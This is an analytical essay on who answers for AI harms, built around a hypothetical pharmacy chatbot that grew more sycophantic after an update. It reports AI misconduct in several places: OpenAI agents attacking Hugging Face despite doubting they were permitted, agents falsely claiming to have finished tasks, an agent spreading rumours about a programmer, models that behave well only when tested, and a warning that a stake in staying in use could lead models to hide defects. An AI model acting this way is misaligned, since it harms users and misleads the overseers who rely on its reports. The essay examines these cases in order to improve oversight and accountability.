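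The pharmacy's model may also give in to the pharmacist, as it does to customers. It may apologise if she accuses it of giving dangerous advice, then agree with her if she argues that the advice was fine. Neither reply explains what led to the advice.

Models do better when they have to reason in writing. During the attack on Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's agents wrote down its doubt that the attack was allowed and its reason for going ahead. This written record is much closer to a real answer, though it may be incomplete.

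Sanctions are the hardest test for a present-day model to meet. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, compares a scientist with an AI agent that runs simulations. Either could relax a check to make a failed simulation look successful. The scientist knows that this could damage her career, which affects her decision. The agent has no career, and although its operators can retrain it or shut it down afterwards, DeBardeleben regards this as engineering rather than a sanction, because the agent had nothing of its own at stake when it acted. It might relax the check even if it predicted that people would discover the problem.

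A developer could try to give a model something to lose, such as an interest in staying in use. DeBardeleben warns that the model might then resist being shut down or hide its defects. Its self-reports would also become less reliable, because a model that expected to be withdrawn for admitting a change would have a reason to deny it.

### People misreport their reasons too

The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study did not know why they had chosen the right-hand stockings, but we would still hold them responsible if they had stolen a pair. If people can be responsible without knowing their own reasons, it seems unfair to make self-knowledge a condition of a model's responsibility.

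The law does not rely much on introspection either. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) describes *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 case in which a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later claimed he had been joking. The court asked what his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed to the buyer, and held him to the deal. Courts also usually infer intent from the circumstances in criminal cases.

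A wrong self-report therefore does not by itself excuse anyone, including a model. But the model may still not be responsible, because people's responsibility also depends on other things. Suppose a human assistant at the pharmacy gives the same bad advice and is sincerely mistaken about why. She can still learn from what happened. Next month she will be the same person and will remember the complaint. Her manager can show her the record and discipline her, and she can decide to check every question about blood thinners from then on.

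If the pharmacist persuades the model that it was wrong, the effect normally ends with the conversation. The developer can use the complaint to retrain the model, but then the developer is the one who learned from it.

Of these differences, memory seems to matter least, since we blame a drunk driver even if he remembers nothing of the accident. It matters more that the assistant persists and can change her behaviour in response to criticism.

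They are also differences between people and current products, which developers could reduce. *The Artificial Self*, a paper on how AI systems understand their own identity, imagines a law that lets an AI run only on a single robot and forbids anyone to pause or copy it. The paper warns that if AI systems were made more like people in this way, researchers would have to give up much of their current practice of placing models in simulated situations and reading their internal states. Changes that made a system easier to hold responsible would therefore also make it harder to check.

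### Which thing would be responsible

When a person causes harm, it is usually obvious whom to blame, but "the AI" could refer to several things. *The Artificial Self* lists possibilities including the weights, one conversation, the character the model presents, the model together with its tools and memory, and the whole series of versions.

The conversation with the man is the most direct candidate for responsibility, because it contains the bad advice. But it ended before anyone knew about the harm, so there is nothing left to sanction. Thousands of other conversations ran on the same weights, and most of them went well.

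The weights last longer and are the source of the disposition. But if the developer repairs the model by retraining it, the weights in use are no longer the ones that produced the advice, so punishing the repaired model would be like punishing someone's replacement.

The character may have seemed the same to customers before and after March, with the same name and friendly tone. In that sense it persisted through change, as a person does. But the developer can produce the same character with different weights, and the character has no memory or property of its own.

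The pharmacist's question therefore has more than one correct answer. The conversation had only just begun, so it had not changed. The developer had replaced one set of weights with another, so the weights had not changed gradually in use. The character had changed, which was what she wanted to know. Even a model with excellent self-knowledge would have to work out which of these she meant.

Asking a model whether it is its weights, its character or something else does not settle the question. *The Artificial Self* reports that models often follow the user's cues about what they are. In its experiments, telling a model which of these to identify with could change its behaviour as much as giving it a different goal.

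The model together with its prompts, tools and stored conversations may be the best candidate for being held responsible, because it has records and can change in response to them. But the developer and the chain put that system together and decide what it remembers, so holding it responsible leads back to holding them responsible.

### Making the system a legal person

Alexander, Simon and Pinard report in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) that AI systems are legal objects, not legal persons, in every jurisdiction that has ruled on the question. When an object causes harm, courts usually look for a person to hold responsible, such as its manufacturer or owner. Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility by arguing that its website's chatbot was a separate entity, responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument, according to a law firm's article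 on Mondaq.

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) would hold some AI systems responsible where this helps. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately for practical ends. A court could sanction an AI without anyone deciding that it was conscious or should be able to vote. Their main example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner has died. If it harms someone, there may be nobody to sue. They compare it to a ship, which a court can seize and sell if its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A court could similarly seize the agent's money or stop its software.

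This proposal requires what Leibo and colleagues call addressability, a stable identity through which people can find the system and make it bear consequences. It does not require self-knowledge. The system would also need money to compensate victims. The pharmacy's model has none, and there is little reason to give it any when two companies are already answerable for it.

Alexander and colleagues read the law on ships differently. They think a court that seizes a ship is taking control of property whose owner is absent or unknown, not holding the ship responsible. They add that when the law makes a river a person, the person is strictly an organisation of people with duties towards the river. These arguments weaken the precedent more than the proposal, because Leibo and colleagues mainly want an arrangement that works. A victim who receives the agent's money may not care how the court describes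 it. But seizing an ownerless agent's money may deter nobody, whereas a shipowner who loses a ship has a reason to be more careful with the next one.

Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a related objection from Shruti Rajagopalan, who argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for controlling AI agents. For two thousand years, she writes, nonhuman legal persons such as corporations and Hindu idols have acted through human officeholders, who can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced under the law.

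Alexander and colleagues do not rule out personhood for future systems. They distinguish persons that the law creates, such as corporations, from persons that it recognises because of what they are, such as human beings. They expect that treating some advanced systems as objects will eventually lead to contradictions in the law. Self-knowledge might matter if the law had to decide whether to recognise an AI as a person because of what it is, but it makes no difference to whether the law can make an AI a person in the way it does a corporation.

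### Keeping responsibility with people

Gervais and Nay think the law can deal with AI agents without making them persons. It already holds employers responsible for what their employees do at work, and it attributes intentions to companies, which have no minds. It can attribute an AI system's conduct to the people and organisations behind it in much the same way, which makes the AI what Gervais and Nay call "the means of attribution, not its target" (quoted in Mondaq).

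They list five factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose:

- how far the system went beyond what people had told it to do
- whether it kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it
- how hard it is to explain or reconstruct its behaviour
- where it was in use, and whether its users were vulnerable

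The pharmacy's model showed little initiative and pursued no goal of its own, but patients relied on it for medical advice and nobody could easily explain why it had given in. Accurate self-reports are not one of the factors. At most, they would make a model less opaque.

This approach is better for deciding who pays than who is to blame. An employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake without having done anything wrong, and the chain could be in the same position. The man would be compensated, but the gap in culpability would remain. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes this difference easy to miss.

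*Law-Following AI* proposes that AI agents themselves have legal duties about as broad as people's. To obey them, an agent would have to judge whether an action was legal. For that, it would need to know the law and the situation more than it would need to know itself.

A group at Harvard has proposed borrowing from the law on dogs and their owners. In Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), the legal scholar Jordi Weinstock sorts AI agents by how dangerous they are and whether an owner controls them. Air Canada's chatbot, which had offered a discount the airline did not want to honour, is a Pomeranian because it did little harm and had an obvious owner. A military system is a pit bull, dangerous but owned. An agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who rejected its code is a fox because it did limited harm but had no clear owner. An ownerless agent that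 can empty someone's crypto wallet is a wolf.

Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes Weinstock's proposal that agents carry digital dog tags showing their owner and permissions. For agents that nobody can trace to a person, he suggests liability like a corporation's, and mentions insurance pools and compensation funds.

The comparison with dogs is helpful because nobody expects a dog to explain itself. Its owner learns that it has become aggressive by watching it or from the neighbours. The comparison also shows how an unnoticed change can undermine the scheme. A chatbot that answers questions about opening hours is low-risk, like a Pomeranian, but one that talks patients through drug interactions is probably high-risk, like a pit bull, and more so after the update. Its tag could still name the right owner but understate the risk.

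Ownership can also be harder to judge than the four classes suggest. Harvard Magazine presents the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as one version of the wolf scenario. But OpenAI owned the agents and had set them the task. DeBardeleben objects to saying the system "went rogue", because OpenAI had told it to pursue advanced exploitation and relied on containment that failed. In Weinstock's terms, the agents seem more like pit bulls that had escaped.

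DeBardeleben agrees that the organisation using a system should be liable for harm, but argues that liability alone comes too late, because it affects the model only through decisions that people make about it beforehand. The organisation therefore has to limit what the system can do and keep records that others can review. These measures should be stricter when an action could do more harm or would be harder to reverse.

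This also requires no self-knowledge from the model, and it gives a reason not to depend on any. DeBardeleben's main rule is that the process that proposes an action should not be the only one to approve and audit it. The pharmacist left the model to audit itself when she asked it whether it had changed and checked nothing else.

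## What can be asked of human overseers

Whether the pharmacist is to blame for relying on the model's answer depends on what else she could have done. Under the knowledge and control conditions, an overseer is at fault for missing a change only if she had the information to see it and the power to act on it. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) starts from a similar principle, that accountability has to rest on someone with both decisive control and an informed understanding of what the system does.

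An organisation can easily give information and the power to act on it to different people. The pharmacist can read the conversations but may not know about the update. A manager at head office may have received notice of the update and could switch the service off, but never sees the conversations. The pharmacy chain then has two overseers, neither of whom could have prevented the harm alone.

The kind of oversight the chain sets up also matters. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves each decision, from one on the loop, who steps in on exceptions, and one over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. A pharmacist who approved every reply could have stopped the advice about ibuprofen without knowing that the model had changed. But reviewing 10,000 conversations a week at one minute each would take about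 167 hours and require more than four full-time pharmacists. If a program passed her only the 50 or so conversations in which a customer disputes a warning, she could answer those in an hour or two. That would work before and after any update, but only if the chain already knew that disputes were risky. Someone would have to review overall performance to find out that withdrawals had risen from 4% to 22%.

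### The case for holding the chain responsible anyway

The opposing view is that whoever uses a system and profits from it should answer for it, regardless of what they knew. The law firm Dickinson Wright, in *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), describes courts as consistent on this: "if you use the tool, you own what the tool does." The firm cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, which treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it.

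Three good reasons support this view. The chain chose to let a model advise patients and saves money by doing so. The man in hospital dealt only with the chain and may not know which company built the model. If ignorance were a complete excuse, the chain would be better off not checking for problems.

The best-known example is the Air Canada chatbot case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) reports that Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It replied that customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. Moffatt relied on this, but Air Canada refused the refund because its policy did not allow retroactive applications. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, even though the correct information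 was elsewhere on its website.

In *Moffatt*, the tribunal found that Air Canada had a duty to take reasonable care that its information was accurate. The airline knew its refund policy and could have compared the chatbot's answers with it, so the case does not quite show that a business is responsible for its chatbot regardless of what the business knew. The pharmacy chain knew that warfarin and ibuprofen are dangerous together, but not that its model had started to give in more often. *Moffatt* leaves open whether reasonable care includes testing for such a change, because the decision did not depend on one.

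I find the argument from profit convincing for the chain and weak for the pharmacist.

The chain can demand notice of updates, keep records and pay for tests, so it is partly responsible for what it doesn't know. The pharmacist has only the information, time and authority that the chain gives her. It can therefore be fair to make the chain pay for the man's treatment but unfair to discipline the pharmacist.

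### The moral crumple zone

Blame for an accident often falls on the nearest human operator, even when that person had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the operator to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash. The car's crumple zone protects the driver, but an operator who takes the blame protects the technology.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve then jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps,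 and over a third of the uranium core melted.

A *Los Angeles Times* headline soon blamed the accident "primarily on human error". The presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures, although its report also described problems throughout the system. Without denying that the operators made serious mistakes, Elish objects that this account leaves out the designers who gave them misleading readings, the managers who had known about the clogging for weeks, and the regulators who overlooked poor maintenance.

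Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, caused it to indicate that it had not delivered a dose when it had, and technicians gave patients massive overdoses as a result. Lawsuits and press reports blamed the manufacturer and its software. Elish points out that the technicians could have learned of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain. Elish adds that by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault.

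Like the technicians, the pharmacist got a false reading from the service and no other sign of trouble. But her job is to supervise the service, and there is a record of her asking whether the update had changed how the model handled warnings. The chain could cite that record as proof that she suspected a change and did not follow it up. She could equally cite it to show that she tried to check and that nobody had given her a better way.

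### Having the information and missing the error

Even an overseer with all the relevant facts can miss an error because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this bias in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 participating doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

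Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Graders who did not know which doctors had received the errors scored the diagnostic reasoning. Doctors with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a margin of error from 8.3 to 19.7. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

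If the flawed advice did no harm in the three cases without errors, the gap in the other three was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show how much of this gap was harm. Part of it may be help that the doctors with flawed advice did not get. The trial also tested medical advice, not a model's statements about itself. Still, these doctors had the facts of each case and were completely free to reject the advice, which is more than the pharmacist had.

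A warning at the right moment may help. In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. Because they saw both cues, the trial can't show how much each one helped. The benchmark figure could become misleading after an update because it describes one version of ChatGPT, while the other models would still rate each new recommendation.

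The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably. If the pharmacist has to fill in a long form to report a withdrawn warning, the chain should expect fewer reports.

### A new model under the same name

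Experience normally helps an overseer notice when something is wrong. A pharmacist who has read hundreds of conversations has a rough idea of how the service behaves. But if the provider replaces the model and keeps the product name, she may not know that her experience is with the old model.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) showed that a model's behavior can change while its name stays the same. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would give. The share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around its code. A person could easily delete the marks, but software that ran the code automatically would have failed. Those versions are long out of date, but the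 same thing can happen with any product. OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 also reached users under an unchanged name, GPT-4o.

Developers including OpenAI and Anthropic have offered business customers fixed versions of their models alongside general names that switch to the newest version. Choosing a fixed version, known as pinning, keeps the weights the same until the provider retires that version. The chain must still change versions eventually, but it can test the new one before patients use it. Pinning covers only the model, so a new system prompt could still alter the service. A chain that buys a finished chatbot from another company may not be able to choose the version.

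Such a chain has to rely on its contract. Walter (2026), in *Your AI Contract Is Probably Not Addressing One Important Question*, advises companies to ask whether the provider can materially change the service without notice, how much notice it must give, and whether they can keep the existing version for a transition period. Walter, a business lawyer, is mainly worried about disruption, but a transition period would also let the pharmacy chain run both versions on the same conversations.

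### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act addresses both the information and the power that overseers need, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice unexpected performance, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop the system.

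Article 26 sets out the duties of deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use a system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and, if they have reason to think it poses a risk, tell the provider and suspend its use. They must keep any logs they control for at least six months. If the pharmacy's logs included the text of conversations, it could still use them in March to check how the old version had behaved.

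Neither article requires a deployer to compare a new version with the old one, although unexpected performance is hard to notice without a record of what to expect. The trials in Pakistan also point to a gap in the Act. Training and awareness are among its main remedies for automation bias, but the doctors in the first trial had already had 20 hours of training.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The pharmacy's chatbot might count as a medical device, in which case the later date would probably apply. If it is neither a listed use nor part of a regulated product, Articles 14 and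 26 do not cover it.

### Contracts that make the customer responsible

Providers' contracts often make the business customer responsible for the AI's mistakes. Dickinson Wright quotes one large provider's updated Commercial Terms as making the customer "solely responsible" for them. The provider is probably Meta, because National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* describes Meta terms, also called Commercial Terms, that put responsibility for AI errors entirely on customers from 30 October 2026. Businesses cannot negotiate these terms and accept them by continuing to use Meta's products.

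Other suppliers have terms similar to Meta's. OpenAI's *Business Terms* make the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for evaluating whether they are accurate and appropriate for the customer's purpose. A separate OpenAI services agreement contains nearly the same clause. Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI*, which discusses contracts under UK law, says that suppliers usually refuse to guarantee accurate output and leave that risk with the customer.

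The argument for such clauses is reasonable. A developer that sells one model to thousands of firms cannot check every use, and a pharmacy chain knows far more about drug interactions than most developers do. But the chain can evaluate only the version it has. If it tested the model carefully in February and the developer replaced it in March without notice, the clause makes the chain responsible for an evaluation it did not know it had to repeat. A fairer contract would pair the chain's duty to evaluate the model with a duty on the developer to announce changes.

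The clauses divide responsibility only between the provider and the chain. The man in hospital never agreed to them, so they do not by themselves stop him from suing either company.

Anthropic's updated usage policy also requires human oversight of decisions with a high impact on people's rights or wellbeing. The policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026). Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* reports that in high-risk uses, particularly in health, law and finance, a human must have the authority to review and change Claude's recommendations. If this covers advice to customers about medicines, a service that sends replies straight to them would need redesigning. The rule lets the overseer review and change individual answers, but she would still need to be told about updates.

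### A fixed set of test cases

An overseer can help most by keeping a fixed set of test conversations and rerunning it after every update. The pharmacy chain could use 100 of its stored disputes, each cut off right after the customer objects. A pharmacist would then count how many of the model's next replies withdraw the warning, ideally without knowing which version wrote them. The conversations and the system prompt have to stay the same, or a difference in the count may come from the test instead of the model.

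The chain should decide in advance how many withdrawals will lead it to act. Suppose it sets the limit at 10 in 100 independent tests. If the model still gives in 4% of the time, the chance of reaching that limit is about 0.7%. If the rate has risen to 22%, the chance of staying below the limit is about 0.05%, so the chain would almost certainly catch the change. It would usually miss a rise from 4% to 8%, because the count would reach 10 only about 28% of the time. Detecting that rise reliably would take several hundred more conversations.

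If the provider does not announce updates, the chain can run the set every week. With 52 runs a year and no change in the model, it would have about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm. A second run of 100 would usually show whether an alarm was false. Testing is also useful for a single shop, which sees too few real disputes to notice a change quickly but can stage 100 in an afternoon.

A fixed set of cases covers only the risks that somebody thought to include. The pharmacy's set should also contain questions about doses, pregnancy and children's medicines, and staff should add a case whenever a complaint reveals a new problem, keeping the original cases as a separate baseline. When the count reaches the limit, someone with the authority to return to the old version or send disputed warnings to a pharmacist needs to be told.

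Nobody should count the model's own reassurance as one of these checks. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers worked with AI agents for two weeks, often trying to make them fail. In several cases an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. For instance, an agent said it had deleted confidential information that was still accessible. Those agents misreported what they had just done, which should be easier to report than a change between versions. The pharmacist can still ask her model whether an update has changed it. A "yes" would be a good reason to run the tests early, but she should run them as planned even if the answer is "no".

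## What can be asked of developers

Unlike the pharmacy chain, the developer always knows when it has updated the model. If it releases the new version without noticing that the model now gives in more often, a person who is harmed can sue the developer in two main ways. A negligence claim depends on whether the developer took reasonable care, while strict product liability depends on whether the product was defective, so even a careful developer may have to pay damages.

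### Negligence

*Panel* (Keith, 2026) reports on a discussion of AI agents at the Congressional Internet Caucus. According to the report, a negligence claim generally requires that the defendant had a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused an injury the law recognises.

Failing to notice a change is not a defence in itself, because negligence covers what the developer should have known. It is harder to settle how precisely the developer had to foresee the harm. It could not have predicted the exact conversation, but since OpenAI withdrew its flattering update in April 2025, every developer has had reason to know that further training can make a model agree too readily. If a court asks whether the developer could have foreseen this kind of failure, it will probably say yes. The man must also show that a reasonable test would have caught the change.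 He can easily do so here, because running 100 staged disputes with each version would almost certainly have revealed it.

In California, a developer can no longer defend itself by arguing that the model gave the advice on its own. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since 1 January 2026, which bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". An analysis prepared for the Legislature gives the example of a system that misdiagnoses a patient, where the defendant might otherwise claim to be excused because the system acted independently.

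The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban narrow but targeted. A defendant can still present evidence about causation, what was foreseeable, and the fault of others. So the pharmacy's developer could not argue that "the model did it", but could argue that nobody had reason to expect this training to weaken medical warnings, or that the chain should not have used a general assistant for medicines. The ban also applies to the chain, because it used the model.

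### Five layers of human choice

In a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Martin Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, proposes a way to sort out these competing arguments. *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, in The Brighter Side of News, describes how he traces a harm through five layers of human decisions. The right-hand column applies these layers to the pharmacy, assuming the developer wanted a friendlier assistant.

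| Layer | What people decide | Pharmacy case |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the system should achieve | The developer aims for friendliness |
| Training and alignment | Data, design and feedback | It trains on conversations in which the assistant often gives in |
| Deployment | Audience, purpose, permissions and safeguards | The chain lets the model advise patients about medicines |
| Use | Instructions, and attempts to manipulate the system | The man says he has always taken both drugs |
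| Ongoing care | Monitoring and responding to failures | Nobody compares the versions or counts withdrawn warnings |

At each layer, Hilbert asks who made the decision, whether it caused foreseeable harm that a reasonable alternative could have reduced, and how to divide responsibility under the applicable law. A user who deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards is in a different position from someone harmed in ordinary use. The man with the warfarin was an ordinary user, since patients often tell pharmacists what they have always done.

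The framework is good at preventing one party's failure from hiding another's. It doesn't assign percentages of responsibility, and Hilbert doesn't claim it can. In the pharmacy case, it leaves open who should have compared the versions, because either company could be responsible for ongoing care.

Hilbert identifies four problems that would make his framework hard to enforce: long supply chains, evidence hidden in opaque systems, changes after release, and courts that work much more slowly than AI. For supply chains, he points to the American law on hazardous waste cleanup, under which one company can be made to pay the full cost if the harm cannot be divided. For missing evidence, he suggests presuming that a company was careless when foreseeable harm occurs, unless it can show it took adequate care.

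### Strict liability in the European Union

The European Union has already adopted rules of this kind for product liability. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states had until 9 December to put it into national law. The directive counts software as a product, and DataGuidance's *EU* notes that its preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

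Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This test does not depend on what the developer knew, so a product can be defective even if the developer did not notice the change that made it unsafe. The court considers how people could be expected to use the product, what its intended users need, and how any ability to keep learning affects the product.

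Under the Directive, a manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. Article 11 removes this defence when the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, including an update it supplies or authorises. The pharmacy's developer therefore couldn't defend itself by showing that the version it first sold was safe.

A product is not defective merely because a better one was already on the market, so the man would not win just by proving that the old version gave in to 4% of disputes and the new one to 22%. He would have to argue that patients are entitled to expect a medical assistant to keep a correct warning when they object. The comparison would support that argument by showing that a safer model was possible.

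He also has to prove his case against a company that holds nearly all the evidence. Under Article 9, if he makes his claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results for both versions. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if he shows that they are likely and technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure. Once he has established the defect, the court presumes that it caused his injury if the injury is typical of such a defect. Bleeding is the expected injury when a warning about blood thinners is withdrawn. The developer can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

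The developer's best remaining defence is to prove that, while the product was in its control, scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is objective, so this defence doesn't help a developer that failed to think of disputed warnings. It could help one whose model behaved well whenever it recognised a test, if no known method would have revealed that it behaved differently at other times. A developer could also argue that it supplied information, as a publisher does, and that the man's complaint is about the information and not the software.

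Under Article 13, a third party's mistakes, such as the pharmacist's, would not reduce what the developer owes the man, but the man's own fault could. If the chain sells the chatbot under its own name, it counts as a manufacturer too, and he can claim the full amount from either company. Under Article 15, no contract can limit his claim.

The Directive protects only human beings, and only against death, injury (including psychological harm), property damage, and loss of data they do not use for professional purposes. It would not cover a refund like the one Air Canada's chatbot wrongly promised, or the attack on Hugging Face.

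American law is less settled. Dickinson Wright reports that a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go forward in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* describes a bill that would create a federal product liability claim for harm caused by AI systems. Grande's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (2026) reports that a House Democrat has drafted another bill to make it easier to sue developers.

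### Models that never go on sale

The attack on Hugging Face also shows a limit of rules that apply only to products on the market. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to secure them and report serious incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* argues that these duties begin only when a provider places a model on the market, and OpenAI never sold the research model that did most of the damage. This is probably right, because Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the duties could apply to that part of the incident if the model was on sale in the EU at the time.

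The product liability Directive is similarly limited, because it exempts a manufacturer that proves it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A negligence claim does not require a sale, and California's ban on the autonomy defence covers anyone who developed or used the AI. Ordinary negligence may therefore be a victim's main way to get compensation for harm caused by internal models. But the victim would have to prove carelessness, and outsiders have the least access to evidence when a model is internal.

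### Crimes that require intent

The main American law on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. Dickinson Wright points out that such laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know its agent was breaking in. A developer that did not notice a change in its agent therefore has close to a complete defence under these laws. Keith reports that participants in the Caucus discussion also warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent did something illegal, though some criminal laws require only recklessness.

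Roughly, a person is reckless if she knows of a serious risk and takes it anyway. A company that saw its agents reach the internet without permission and carried on would fit that description better than one that saw nothing. Courts often treat what employees learn in their work as known to the company, so a company may count as reckless even if its leaders never heard about the risk.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they "knew, or had reason to know" that an agent could hack and did not take reasonable precautions (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*). Operators would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage by hacking. When Hawley outlined the bill earlier, he compared AI agents to any other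 product that a company makes recklessly (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*).

The developer's part of the standard refers to what an agent can do, not what it tends to do. An update can make an agent much more likely to hack without making it any better at hacking. A developer that already knew the agent could hack would then be liable for failing to have safeguards, even if it had not noticed the change. This makes sense for hacking, where a capable agent is dangerous enough to justify safeguards whatever its tendencies. It would work badly for medical advice, because every model that can discuss medicines can give bad advice about them.

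The senators announced the bill on 1 October 2026, and Dickinson Wright was still describing it as a proposal on 9 November. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress that month. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that voters seem to want action on AI, but that what form it will take is unclear. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce this one if it does not pass by early January 2027.

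### A self-report as notice

What a developer knew, or had reason to know, matters for all these standards except strict liability, so it also matters whether a model's report about itself gives the developer notice of a change.

Suppose the developer asks the new version, before release, how it handles customers who dispute a warning. The model answers that it now tends to back down, and the developer releases it without checking. The answer should count against the developer even though models' self-reports are unreliable, because a warning can give notice of a fault without proving it. If a neighbour who is often wrong says he can smell gas, it is still worth checking the stove, because checking takes a minute and a leak could kill someone. In the earlier calculation, a report of deliberate underperformance was right about 1 time in 10, but a 1 in 10 chance of a dangerous fault is plenty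 of reason to run a test.

If the model answers that nothing has changed, the developer can't reasonably rely on that. In the same calculation, the absence of a report was even weaker evidence, and models have denied interference that showed up in their inner layers. A developer also has less excuse than the pharmacist for trusting the answer, because it can be expected to know this research.

Even if a model's reports about itself are unreliable, a warning can count against the developer, while a reassurance can do little in the developer's defence. This is because the developer uses a warning to decide whether to run a test, but would be using a reassurance to justify not running one. A reassurance could deserve more weight if the developer had shown that the model's answers about that kind of behaviour change when the behaviour does.

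Warnings can also be too common to mean much. In almost a fifth of its answers, Llama 3.3 70B reported traits that nobody had trained it to have. If every such report counted as notice, a developer would have notice of nearly everything. It makes more sense to count a warning that appears in the new version but not the old one, as happened with the self-ratings of the models trained on wrong trivia answers. Even then, an ignored warning shows that the developer knew of a possible problem, not that it knew the model had changed. That is usually enough for negligence and may support a charge of recklessness, but it is weak evidence of intent.

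### Whether this rewards not asking

If an AI system's recorded warning about itself can be used against its developer in court, while its reassurances count for little as evidence, the developer's lawyers may advise never asking the system about itself. The developer and everyone else would then know less about the system.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, would judge each party on the information it had or could reasonably be expected to have. A developer that never asked an obvious question would then be treated like one that asked and ignored the answer. Negligence law already largely works this way. Strict liability also removes most of the incentive to stay ignorant, because a developer is liable whether or not it knew of the risk.

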